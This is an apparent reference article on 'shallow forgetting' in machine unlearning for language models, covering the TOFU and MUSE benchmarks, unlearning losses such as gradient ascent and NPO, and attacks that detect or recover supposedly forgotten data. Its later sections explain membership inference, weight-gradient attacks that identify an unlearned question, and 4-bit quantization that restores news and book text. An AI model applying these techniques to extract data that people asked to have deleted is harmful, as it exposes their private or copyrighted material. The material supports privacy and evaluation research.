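# Shallow forgetting in language models: evidence from the privacy and copyright unlearning benchmarks

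## The benchmarks, the methods and what counts as forgetting

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which memorize part of the text they are trained on. An unlearning method changes the model so that it stops producing a given set of documents or facts. The result is sometimes shallow forgetting, which some researchers call suppression or obfuscation. In this case, the model no longer shows the data on ordinary tests but still holds it in a form that someone can recover.

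People who want data removed from a model usually cite privacy or copyright. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to have companies erase their personal data, with some exceptions, and California has a comparable law. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that machine learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as stored records, but that this reading is still disputed. On copyright, Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Researchers have extracted verbatim or nearly verbatim text of some protected works from some models. Lemley and Cooper take this as evidence that a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior,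 encode those works in some form.

The obvious remedy is to delete the data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. This discards all the earlier training, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. One retraining would also not be enough, because requests keep arriving. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, describe two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days per request, so the company must finish with the first request before it receives the second. The unlearning methods in their study need very little computation by comparison. One update step took between 4 and 9 seconds on eight graphics processors, so ten passes over 800,000 tokens of news would take roughly twenty minutes or less.

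An experiment on forgetting still needs a retrained model, because nothing else shows how a model behaves when it has not been trained on the data. Benchmarks produce one with little compute by confining the problem to fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset. Researchers start from a base model that was not trained on the data and make two copies. They fine-tune one copy on both the forget set, which is the data to remove, and the retain set, which is the data whose effect should stay. This copy is the original model (some papers call it the target model), and they apply unlearning to it. They fine-tune the other copy on the retain set alone to get the retrained model. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) justifies this by arguing that the base model's pretraining contained none of the data, so the short run amounts to retraining from scratch on the retain set.

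### TOFU: invented authors

*TOFU*, a "task of fictitious unlearning" (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), was motivated by the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a chatbot to forget them. It is hard to check what a web-sized training set contains about such a person, so the researchers invented people instead. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each consisting of 20 question-answer pairs, for 4,000 pairs in all. In a first trial with a loose prompt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and words like "echoes", "tides" and "whispers" kept recurring in their book titles. The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and seeded the titles with keywords from real books.

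TOFU has three forget sets, which cover 1%, 5% and 10% of its authors (2, 10 and 20 people, with 40, 200 and 400 questions respectively). The splits, named forget01, forget05 and forget10, are still in use, for instance in *ICCU* (2026). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU a "de facto testbed".

TOFU's main measure of forgetting starts from a quantity called the truth ratio. For a question *q*, it compares the probability that the model gives to wrong answers with the probability that it gives to the right one:

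$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A_{\text{pert}}|}\sum_{\hat a \in A_{\text{pert}}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here *ã* is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the set *A*<sub>pert</sub> holds five similarly worded answers that each contain a false fact. The exponents correct for answer length. For example, one question asks for the main genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro. The paraphrased answer gives historical fiction, and a false one gives romance. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data, and a paraphrase can detect models that no longer favor that wording but still favor the fact. The ratio is low for a model that has learned Montenegro's genre and higher for one that was never trained on her name, since that model is unlikely to strongly favor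 one genre over the other.

Forget quality then compares two models over the whole forget set. The researchers compute the truth ratio for every question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the two collections of numbers. The test takes the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \sup_x \,|F_U(x) - F_R(x)|,$$

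and turns it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test cannot tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the authors, and the usual threshold is 0.05. As a check, Maini and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on all 200 authors with one that had not seen the last 10%, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10<sup>-19</sup>.

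None of the four simple methods tested did well. On the 1% split, forget quality for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, never rose above 0.01. On larger splits, some models reached a high forget quality, but only after they had become useless for other questions.

TOFU's forget quality measure has two weaknesses. A high p-value means only that the test found no significant difference, which is more likely when there are few questions. With the 40 questions of the 1% split, the test needs a gap of about 0.30 to reject at the 5% level, while with 300 questions a gap of about 0.11 is enough. Maini and colleagues themselves point out the second weakness: a model that outputs gibberish gives similar, very low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios can match those of the retrained model. They therefore report forget quality next to model utility, the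 harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts, which drops sharply if any score is near zero.

### MUSE: news articles and Harry Potter

Lee and colleagues built MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) around real news articles and novels instead of short answers about invented people. The News part uses BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens in the forget set and 1.6 million tokens from other articles in the retain set. Its base model is Llama-2-7B, which Meta released before the articles appeared. The Books part has a forget set of 1.1 million tokens from the Harry Potter novels. Its retain set is 0.5 million tokens from a fan-written encyclopedia about the series, because a company that must make its model forget the novels may still want the model to know who Harry Potter is. The base model for Books is ICLM-7B, whose pretraining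 data did not include the novels.

Both of the MUSE scores that matter here rest on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and relates its length to the length of the texts. VerbMem tests whether a model can recite. The model receives the first *l* tokens of a passage *x* from the forget set and continues it, and the score compares the continuation with the real one:

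$$\text{VerbMem}(f, D_{\text{forget}}) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{forget}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\, x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

KnowMem tests whether the model can answer questions about the content:

$$\text{KnowMem}(f, D_{\text{forget}}) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{forget}}|}\sum_{(q,a) \in D_{\text{forget}}} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big)$$

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions from excerpts of the text and kept only those whose answer appears word for word in the excerpt. They also defined a privacy score, PrivLeak, which measures whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was in the training data. The table gives VerbMem and KnowMem for the two reference models on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

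| Corpus and score | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| News, VerbMem | 58.4 (54.1 to 62.9) | 20.8 (18.5 to 23.7) |
| News, KnowMem | 63.9 (58.7 to 69.0) | 33.1 (26.8 to 39.5) |
| Books, VerbMem | 99.8 (99.8 to 99.9) | 14.3 (13.6 to 15.1) |
| Books, KnowMem | 59.4 (52.7 to 66.0) | 28.9 (22.1 to 35.7) |

The original Books model recites the novels almost perfectly, yet it answers questions about them no better than the News model answers questions about its articles. Reciting a text and answering questions about it are evidently different abilities, and an unlearning method can damage one without affecting the other.

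### Why a model that never saw the data does not score zero

The retrained models have seen none of the forget set and still score between 14 and 33. Part of this is because ROUGE-L counts matching words that appear in the same order. Any two passages of English prose share many small words in the same order, and two answers to the same question share even more. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, a question about the occupations of an invented author's parents. The true answer is a florist and a game developer. The paper's retrained model gets both wrong, answering a doctor and a military officer, but its reply contains 11 of the 14 words in the true answer in the same order. Llama-2-7B already had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on the TOFU profiles before any fine-tuning, compared with 0.98 afterwards.

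The rest is real knowledge from permitted sources. A fan encyclopedia covers the characters, spells and plots of the novels, so a model trained only on the encyclopedia can answer some questions about the books. In the News part, Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random, and other BBC reports from the same months probably mention some of the same people and events. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing a document from the training set does not stop a model from producing something like it, since the model generalizes from what remains. Their example is a phone number, which a model may generate from its knowledge of other phone numbers.

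The proper target for VerbMem on News is about 21, so a score of zero on the forget set is a sign of damage. When Lee and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to the News model, VerbMem, KnowMem and the score on the retain set all fell to 0.0 after a single pass over the forget set. The model had stopped answering questions about anything in the benchmark.

### How the methods work

Write π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to text *y* after prompt *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub> for the same probability under the original model. Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent (GA) runs this backwards on the forget set *D*<sub>f</sub>, by minimizing

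$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This loss has no lower bound, because a logarithm can fall without limit, and the updates to the weights do not shrink once the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. Forget quality improves for a few steps, then drops along with the model's usefulness, and the output turns into gibberish. A practitioner can stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable rule for when to do so.

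Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps the rejected half only and puts the forget set there:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

As the probability of the forgotten text goes to zero, this loss approaches zero as well and stops there. Its gradient is that of GA with an extra weight on each example,

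$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the example becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The constant β sets how early this brake takes hold, and as β goes to zero NPO turns back into GA. At β = 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the brake is gentle. An answer whose probability has fallen a thousandfold still has a weight of 0.67. At a fall of 10<sup>20</sup> the weight is 0.02, but for an answer of forty tokens that only takes a drop of about a factor of three per token. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under GA, and only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

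Both methods need help to keep the retain set *D*<sub>r</sub> intact, and researchers usually add one of two terms to the loss. GDR (gradient descent on the retain set) is ordinary training on the data to keep:

$$L_{\text{GDR}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

KLR instead holds the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, as the yardstick:

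$$L_{\text{KLR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

TOFU uses this form; Zhang and colleagues swap the two distributions, which changes the value but not the purpose. The full loss is the forget term plus a multiple of the retain term. GA with GDR is called gradient difference, also written as GradDiff or GA_GDR. The other combinations are written as GA_KLR, NPO_GDR and NPO_KLR.

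NPO was a clear advance on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues report that only NPO and its variants passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the 5% split, and that on the 10% split only NPO with GDR passed it while keeping the model largely useful. But all of these losses depend only on output probabilities. GA and NPO train a model to make certain text unlikely after certain prompts, which it can do either by losing the information or by learning not to express it.

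Another method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, its internal representations of forget-set text move toward a fixed random vector while those of other text stay close to the original. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, which is mainly used on WMDP itself. The published version of the benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

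### Extracted, detected, or still in the weights

"The model has not really forgotten" can mean at least three things, and papers on unlearning do not always keep them apart.

The narrowest claim is that someone can extract the data by getting the model to produce a passage from a novel or a fact about a person. They might ask a plain question, repeat questions many times, or alter the model first. This evidence is concrete because readers can compare the recovered text with the real text. It still requires a comparison with the retrained model, which can guess some answers and may learn others from the attack itself.

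A different claim is that someone can detect that the data was once in the training set, without recovering its text. This kind of test, called membership inference, uses a model's behavior, such as how well it predicts a given text, to judge whether that text was in its training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a certain disease. An outsider who can tell that a patient's record was once in its training data has learned something about the patient. Detection can work even if the model remembers nothing useful, because an outsider can identify the documents if the model does far worse on them than a model that never saw them.

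The broadest claim is that the knowledge remains in the weights. Successful extraction supports this claim if the retrained model does not yield the same material under the same test. Failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another method might have worked. The evidence is always indirect, since nobody can look up a fact in the weights. Shkabrii and colleagues, for example, train a simple linear classifier on retain-set text to predict the next token from the model's internal states, then count how many forget-set tokens it recovers. Such a probe can find information that no longer appears in the model's answers, although it will also guess some common words correctly.

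The law treats the three differently. Lemley and Cooper expect courts in copyright cases to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request under the GDPR might have nothing to do with what the model outputs. They distinguish removal, which takes away the effect of training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. On that view, these methods should produce shallow forgetting, though how shallow it is in practice remains an empirical question.

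### The recovery share

Experiments on unlearning report their results in many units: word overlap, accuracy, the number of names recovered. To put them on a common scale, this reference uses a measure of its own, the recovery share. Let *U*, *O* and *R* be the scores of the unlearned, original and retrained models after all three have gone through the same test. Then

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{U - R}{O - R}.$$

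The share is 0 if the unlearned model reveals no more than a model retrained without the data, and 1 if it reveals as much as the original model. If the test involves an attack, such as a brief round of fine-tuning, the original and retrained models have to undergo it too. Otherwise the share would count information learned during the attack as information the unlearned model had retained.

The measure also works on ordinary tests, without an attack. Lee and colleagues applied NPO_GDR, the combination that did best on TOFU's 10% split, to the News model, and its KnowMem score was then 54.6. The recovery share is (54.6 − 33.1) / (63.9 − 33.1), or 0.70, so by this test the model kept most of its knowledge of the articles. Its VerbMem score, however, was 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8, which gives a share of −0.52. The model could still answer questions about the articles but had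 almost entirely lost the ability to continue them.

A negative share means that the model does worse on the data than one that never saw it. This may reflect general damage and may itself reveal what was in the forget set, so it should not count as more thorough forgetting. Averaging negative shares with positive ones would therefore be misleading, since NPO_GDR would score 0.09 on News and look almost perfect.

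The share is also noisy. The 95% interval for that KnowMem score of 54.6 runs from 47.5 to 61.5, which gives a share anywhere from 0.47 to 0.92, even before counting error in the two reference scores. The share becomes noisier when the reference models score alike, because its denominator is then close to zero. On questions about the News retain set, the original model scores 55.2 and the retrained model 55.0. An unlearned model scoring 45.4, the result for NPO_KLR, would have a meaningless "recovery share" of −48. The measure is informative only where the original model scores clearly higher than the retrained one.

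We cannot compute the true share for experiments that have no retrained model, mainly those on WMDP. Shkabrii and colleagues use random guessing as the target for WMDP, which is 25% on questions with four options, but a model that had never read anything hazardous might still score above 25% using ordinary biology knowledge.

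## Detecting that news articles and books were once in the training data

MUSE's membership inference test checks whether a model predicts the forget set noticeably better or worse than similar text outside its training data. Most unlearning methods fail it, including some that score no higher than the retrained model on VerbMem and KnowMem.

### From token probabilities to PrivLeak

The test uses a score called Min-K% Prob. A language model gives every token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Most tokens are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the text, so the hard ones reveal more. For example, one of the News articles reports that the MP Stuart McDonald has become treasurer of the Scottish National Party. A model that has never seen the article must spread its probability over many possible posts, while a model trained on it may strongly favor "treasurer".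 Min-K% Prob therefore averages over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If *M*(*x*) is that set of tokens in a text *x*, and a minus sign makes higher scores mean less familiar text, the score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{|M(x)|}\sum_{i \in M(x)} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

In their code, Lee and colleagues set K to 40 by default. They compute the score for the texts in the forget set and for those in a held-out set, which neither the original nor the retrained model saw in training. The AUC, or area under the curve, then measures how well the score separates the two sets. It equals the probability that a random forget text scores higher than a random held-out text:

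$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{forget}}) > s(x_{\text{holdout}})\big)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the score does no better than a coin toss. The retrained News model has an AUC of 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected because Lee and colleagues assigned the BBC articles to the forget, retain and held-out sets at random. In MUSE, an AUC near 0 means the model finds almost every forget text more predictable than almost every held-out text. Many papers define the AUC the other way round, so that 1 means a successful attack.

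PrivLeak compares the unlearned model's AUC with that of the retrained model, and the benchmark reports it as a percentage:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Before unlearning, the News model has a PrivLeak of −99.8, so its AUC is 0.47 × (1 − 0.998), or about 0.001. After unlearning with gradient difference, its PrivLeak is 108.1, which gives an AUC of 0.47 × (1 + 1.081), or about 0.98. PrivLeak on News can range from −100 to about 113, so the two models are close to opposite ends of the scale.

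Values at either end of the scale can reveal that the articles were in the training data. At the lower end, the model still predicts the forget articles suspiciously easily, which Lee and colleagues call under-unlearning. At the upper end, called over-unlearning, the model gives them probabilities far below those it would give to articles it had never seen. An attacker can then reverse the rule and pick out the texts with abnormally high scores. Lee and colleagues therefore accept only values between −5 and 5.

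### Eight methods on News and Books

Lee and colleagues tested GA and NPO, each alone and with the two retain terms, along with two methods that need an extra model, made by further fine-tuning the original on the forget set until it overfits. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. Who's Harry Potter (WHP) lowers the probabilities that the overfitted model raises during text generation, without changing the weights. In the table, the AUC is calculated from PrivLeak and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47, and the retain-set score is KnowMem on the data to keep.

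| Model | News PrivLeak | News AUC | News retain-set score | Books PrivLeak | Books retain-set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.2 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.47 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| GA | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| GA_GDR (gradient difference) | 108.1 | 0.98 | 27.3 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| GA_KLR | −96.1 | 0.02 | 44.8 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 0.58 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
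| NPO_GDR | 105.8 | 0.97 | 40.5 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO_KLR | −95.8 | 0.02 | 45.4 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.8 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| WHP | 109.6 | 0.99 | 28.3 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

On News, whether a method over-unlearns or under-unlearns depends much more on the retain term than on the choice between GA and NPO. Both methods over-unlearn with GDR and under-unlearn with KLR. A likely reason is that KLR keeps the model's predictions on retained articles close to those of the original model. The forget articles are also BBC reports from the same months, so KLR probably preserves the model's predictions on them too. Training time does not explain the difference, since NPO_GDR and NPO_KLR both ran for ten passes at the same learning rate.

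Plain GA comes closest to zero on News, with a score of 5.2 that narrowly misses the tolerance band. Lee and colleagues nevertheless write that one algorithm avoids severe leakage, and no other algorithm in the table comes close to the band. But GA also ruined the model, reducing its retain-set score to 0. A model this badly damaged gives low probabilities to forget and held-out articles alike, so the attacker learns little from it.

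No method scores near zero on Books. Six of the eight score between −24 and −44, the task vector leaves the original score unchanged, and WHP overshoots zero, reaching 56.5.

These results also translate into recovery shares. PrivLeak is a linear function of the AUC, so the retrained model's AUC cancels out and the share is just the ratio of two PrivLeak scores:

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_U - \text{AUC}_R}{\text{AUC}_O - \text{AUC}_R} = \frac{\text{PrivLeak}_U}{\text{PrivLeak}_O}$$

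On News, the share is 0.96 for both KLR methods, so they remove almost none of the original membership signal. For gradient difference, it is −1.08. On Books, it ranges from 0.42 to 0.76 for the six GA and NPO methods. Here the share measures how detectable the text is, which can differ greatly from how much of it the model still knows.

### A detectable text need not be an extractable one

Gradient difference and NPO_GDR have almost the same PrivLeak on News, 108.1 and 105.8, and an attacker with access to token probabilities could identify the forget set almost perfectly in either case. Their KnowMem scores on the forget set differ much more, at 31.0 and 54.6, against 33.1 for the retrained model. The model unlearned with gradient difference answers questions about the articles no better than a model that never saw them, although some of that drop is general damage, since its retain-set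 score also fell by half. NPO_GDR left most of that knowledge in place, with a KnowMem recovery share of 0.70.

Over-unlearning is therefore evidence about a model's training history and reveals little about its knowledge. The abnormal scores show that someone trained the model to unlearn these articles, but not that anyone could recover them. Detection alone may be a serious breach for a patient, but it matters much less to a publisher worried about copying.

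Under-unlearning is better evidence of retained text, because the model still gives the exact wording unusually high probabilities. But the model may not write the passage even if it gives it a higher probability than comparable text. For example, GA_KLR has an AUC of 0.02 on News, but its VerbMem is 27.4, much closer to the retrained model's 20.8 than to the original model's 58.4.

A good PrivLeak score doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge either. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a small language model to write candidate loss functions for unlearning, test them and refine the best, with 65 candidates per run. On News, the winning loss reached a PrivLeak of 4.4 and a retain-set score of 48.0, so the model passed the privacy test and remained usable. Its VerbMem of 18.6 was also close to the retrained model's. But its KnowMem on the forget set was still 51.2, compared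 with 33.3 for the retrained model. Using Lee and colleagues' figure for the original model, we get a recovery share of about 0.6.

The good PrivLeak score may also depend on which dataset was used to search for the loss. A loss that Batorski and Swoboda found on TOFU scored −99.8 on News, and even their loss for Books scored −27.3 on News.

### Is the test strong enough, and is it fair?

Critics often say that membership inference barely works on large language models. Developers pretrain these models on trillions of tokens, usually in a single pass, so any one document leaves only a faint trace. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) accept this for pretraining but argue that unlearning creates nearly ideal conditions for an attack, because it makes many passes over a small set of examples.

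The criticism is also weak for the original News model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes over a few million tokens, and Min-K% Prob then separates forget articles from held-out ones almost perfectly. The signal before unlearning would probably be much weaker for text that a model saw only once during pretraining, so the News results don't show what to expect in that case.

A more serious problem is that the forget and held-out texts may differ in ways unrelated to training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can move the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5, and they divide by that AUC partly for this reason. The Books results show that the two sets do differ and that the correction is incomplete. The original model reproduces the novels almost word for word, so its AUC should be near 0, as on News, and its PrivLeak near −100, but its PrivLeak is only −57.5.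 If the retrained model's AUC is about 0.5, the original's is about 0.21, which means that in roughly a fifth of pairs the held-out text is at least as predictable as a passage the model can reproduce. If the retrained AUC is much lower than 0.5, the novels were easier to predict than the held-out text even without training on them.

The retrained AUC for Books cannot be much higher than 0.5 either. WHP has a PrivLeak of 56.5 and no AUC can exceed 1, so the retrained AUC is at most 1/1.565, or 0.64. If it is close to that limit, the AUC for plain GA would be about 0.48. Lee and colleagues class the GA model as under-unlearned, but it recites nothing and answers nothing, and a membership test on it may do no better than chance. The sign of the Books scores is therefore less trustworthy than that of the News scores, where the random division of articles makes the comparison fair.

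Other researchers have responded by giving the test less weight or changing the score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses Min-K% Prob on TOFU's 1% split only as a complementary check, because results depend on how researchers choose the member and non-member texts. Its best method reaches an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for RMU. The paper treats a higher AUC as better forgetting, which would also reward over-unlearning without a retrained model as the target. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for forgetting documents that share facts with retained ones, keeps the comparison with a retrained model but uses a newer score, Min-K%++, to capture subtler differences.

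With either change, the AUC still summarizes a whole set of texts in one number. Suppose unlearning left half of the forget articles with lower scores than any held-out article and pushed the other half above all of them. The AUC would be exactly 0.5 and PrivLeak 6.4, just outside the tolerance band. An attacker who looked for extreme scores in both directions would still identify every forget article.

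*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for single examples instead. The test compares models that learned an example and then unlearned it with models that never trained on it. It estimates how the outputs for that example vary within each group, then checks which group a new model resembles. This comes closer than MUSE's test to what a person who requests deletion would want to know, but it requires many models, while MUSE needs one retrained model.

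### Which question did the model unlearn?

Deepak and colleagues asked whether an attacker can identify an unlearned question without knowing its answer. They used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget a single question-answer pair, drawn from either TOFU or RWKU, a benchmark of facts about 200 real public figures. The attacker must pick the unlearned question out of five, so random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

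Attacks based on outputs did hardly any better. GPT-4, reading the model's answers, identified the unlearned question in 22.5% of cases, and the best attack based on token probabilities did so in 22.7%. With access to the weights, however, Deepak and colleagues identified it 99% of the time. Their attack computes how strongly each question would change the weights in a further training step. The unlearned question produces an unusually large change in the LoRA layers (small sets of added weights that carry the unlearning) relative to the rest of the model. In a harder version with 2,878 possible questions about public figures, the attack still ranked the right one first for 27 of 30 models.

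The near-perfect result depends on the attacker knowing which layers are the LoRA layers. A simpler attack that uses only the overall size of the change found the right question in 40.5% of cases, or 34.6% when all five questions concerned the same topic. The LoRA attack worked about equally well on facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning. This answers part of the criticism above, because unlearning a fact can leave a clear trace even if pretraining left little.

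### Recognizing unlearning from a model's answers

An attacker may also want to know whether a company has unlearned anything at all. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Pal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell original models from unlearned ones, using either their text or their numerical predictions for the next token. Detection accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to detect. They used RMU and NPO to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP, with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, as the retain set. The result therefore does not establish that a model that has forgotten two invented authors or a set of news articles would be as easy to detect.

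*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) applies output-based detection to TOFU and MUSE. The attacker sees only the model's answers, not its token probabilities, and compares how abnormal the answers look for forget-set questions and for other questions. The paper measures the attacker's advantage as the distance of the AUC from 0.5, because an attacker can always reverse scores that rank the two groups the wrong way round. Across eleven unlearning methods on TOFU's 10% split, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this advantage ranged from 0.10 for plain GA to 0.37 for gradient difference, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.87.

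This is much better than Deepak and colleagues managed from text alone, but the tasks differ. A model that has unlearned 400 questions about 20 authors has changed far more than one that has unlearned a single question, and Deepak and colleagues checked that their models still gave plausible answers. The ranking of methods also changes with model size. Gradient difference leaked most at 3 billion weights, but at 8 billion it leaked less than NPO or RMU. For MUSE, the paper reports a score that is higher when a model leaks less. The eleven methods score between 0.68 and 0.89 on News and between 0.75 and 0.90 on Books.

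Tiwary and colleagues also propose a way to hide the traces. Their system generates each answer with the original model, uses the unlearned model to check it for forgotten content, and tries again with the offending words blocked if it finds any. On TOFU, this brought the attacker's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method, which they describe as matching the retrained model. On News, however, leakage got worse for four of the eleven methods. The company also has to keep running the original model, whose weights still contain all of the forget set. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights of either model might be able to extract the data that a user had asked the company to delete.

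## Rounding weights to 4 bits brings back news and book text

Companies routinely compress language models to run on cheaper hardware, commonly through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang (not the Zhang who devised NPO), Wang and colleagues (2024) found that rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits per weight can bring back much of what it had apparently forgotten. They report that models unlearned with a retain term keep an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

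Simple rounding uses only the weights of the unlearned model. It involves no further training and no new text, so any passage that returns cannot have come from the rounding itself.

### How a small update disappears

With *N* bits, a weight can take only 2<sup>N</sup> different values. The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, takes a block of weights, derives a step size Δ from the largest of them, and moves every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ:

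$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. At 4 bits, the rounded values are 200/8 = 25 apart, so every weight from −12.5 to 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 0 to 12, rounding moves it back to 0. At 8 bits, the rounded values are 200/128, or about 1.56, apart, so a weight at 0 rounds to a different value once it moves by about 0.78.

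A weight that starts close to a boundary can cross it with a much smaller change. If the weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change of size δ has about a δ/Δ chance of carrying a weight across a boundary. In the example, a change of 0.25 would alter about 1% of the rounded weights at 4 bits and 16% at 8 bits.

Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly, for two reasons. First, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is low. MUSE uses 10<sup>-5</sup>, while Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model at a peak of 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, thirty times higher. Researchers keep the rate low because large steps on the forget set quickly ruin a model. Second, the retain term discourages large changes. The unlearned model therefore ends up close to the original, and rounding may give the two nearly the same weights.

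### Six methods at three precisions

Zhang and colleagues ran GA and NPO on MUSE, each alone and with each of the two retain terms, and rounded the resulting models' weights to 8 bits and to 4 bits. They also rounded the original model to both precisions and the retrained model to 4 bits. Each cell in the table gives VerbMem, then KnowMem on the forget set. The table omits plain GA, which scored zero on both measures for both corpora at every precision.

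| Model | News, full | News, 8-bit | News, 4-bit | Books, full | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 / 63.9 | 40.8 / 66.4 | 34.2 / 54.4 | 99.8 / 59.4 | 99.0 / 45.1 | 85.3 / 36.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / 33.1 | – | 18.5 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 28.9 | – | 13.6 / 24.1 |
| GA_GDR | 0.0 / 28.9 | 0.0 / 26.9 | 25.0 / 50.1 | 0.0 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.7 | 17.9 / 33.7 |
| GA_KLR | 14.1 / 27.1 | 15.3 / 29.0 | 33.8 / 50.9 | 13.0 / 15.1 | 12.4 / 10.1 | 75.6 / 34.6 |
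| NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 16.2 / 25.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 5.3 |
| NPO_GDR | 0.3 / 46.1 | 0.1 / 44.2 | 33.2 / 51.4 | 0.4 / 13.4 | 0.9 / 14.0 | 66.0 / 31.9 |
| NPO_KLR | 16.6 / 36.6 | 17.0 / 37.2 | 34.1 / 53.7 | 12.4 / 13.7 | 11.7 / 11.2 | 70.9 / 34.2 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes little for the unlearned models. At 4 bits, scores rise again for all four methods with a retain term. On News, three of them are within about four points of the original model at 4 bits on both scores, as one would expect if rounding had largely erased the unlearning update.

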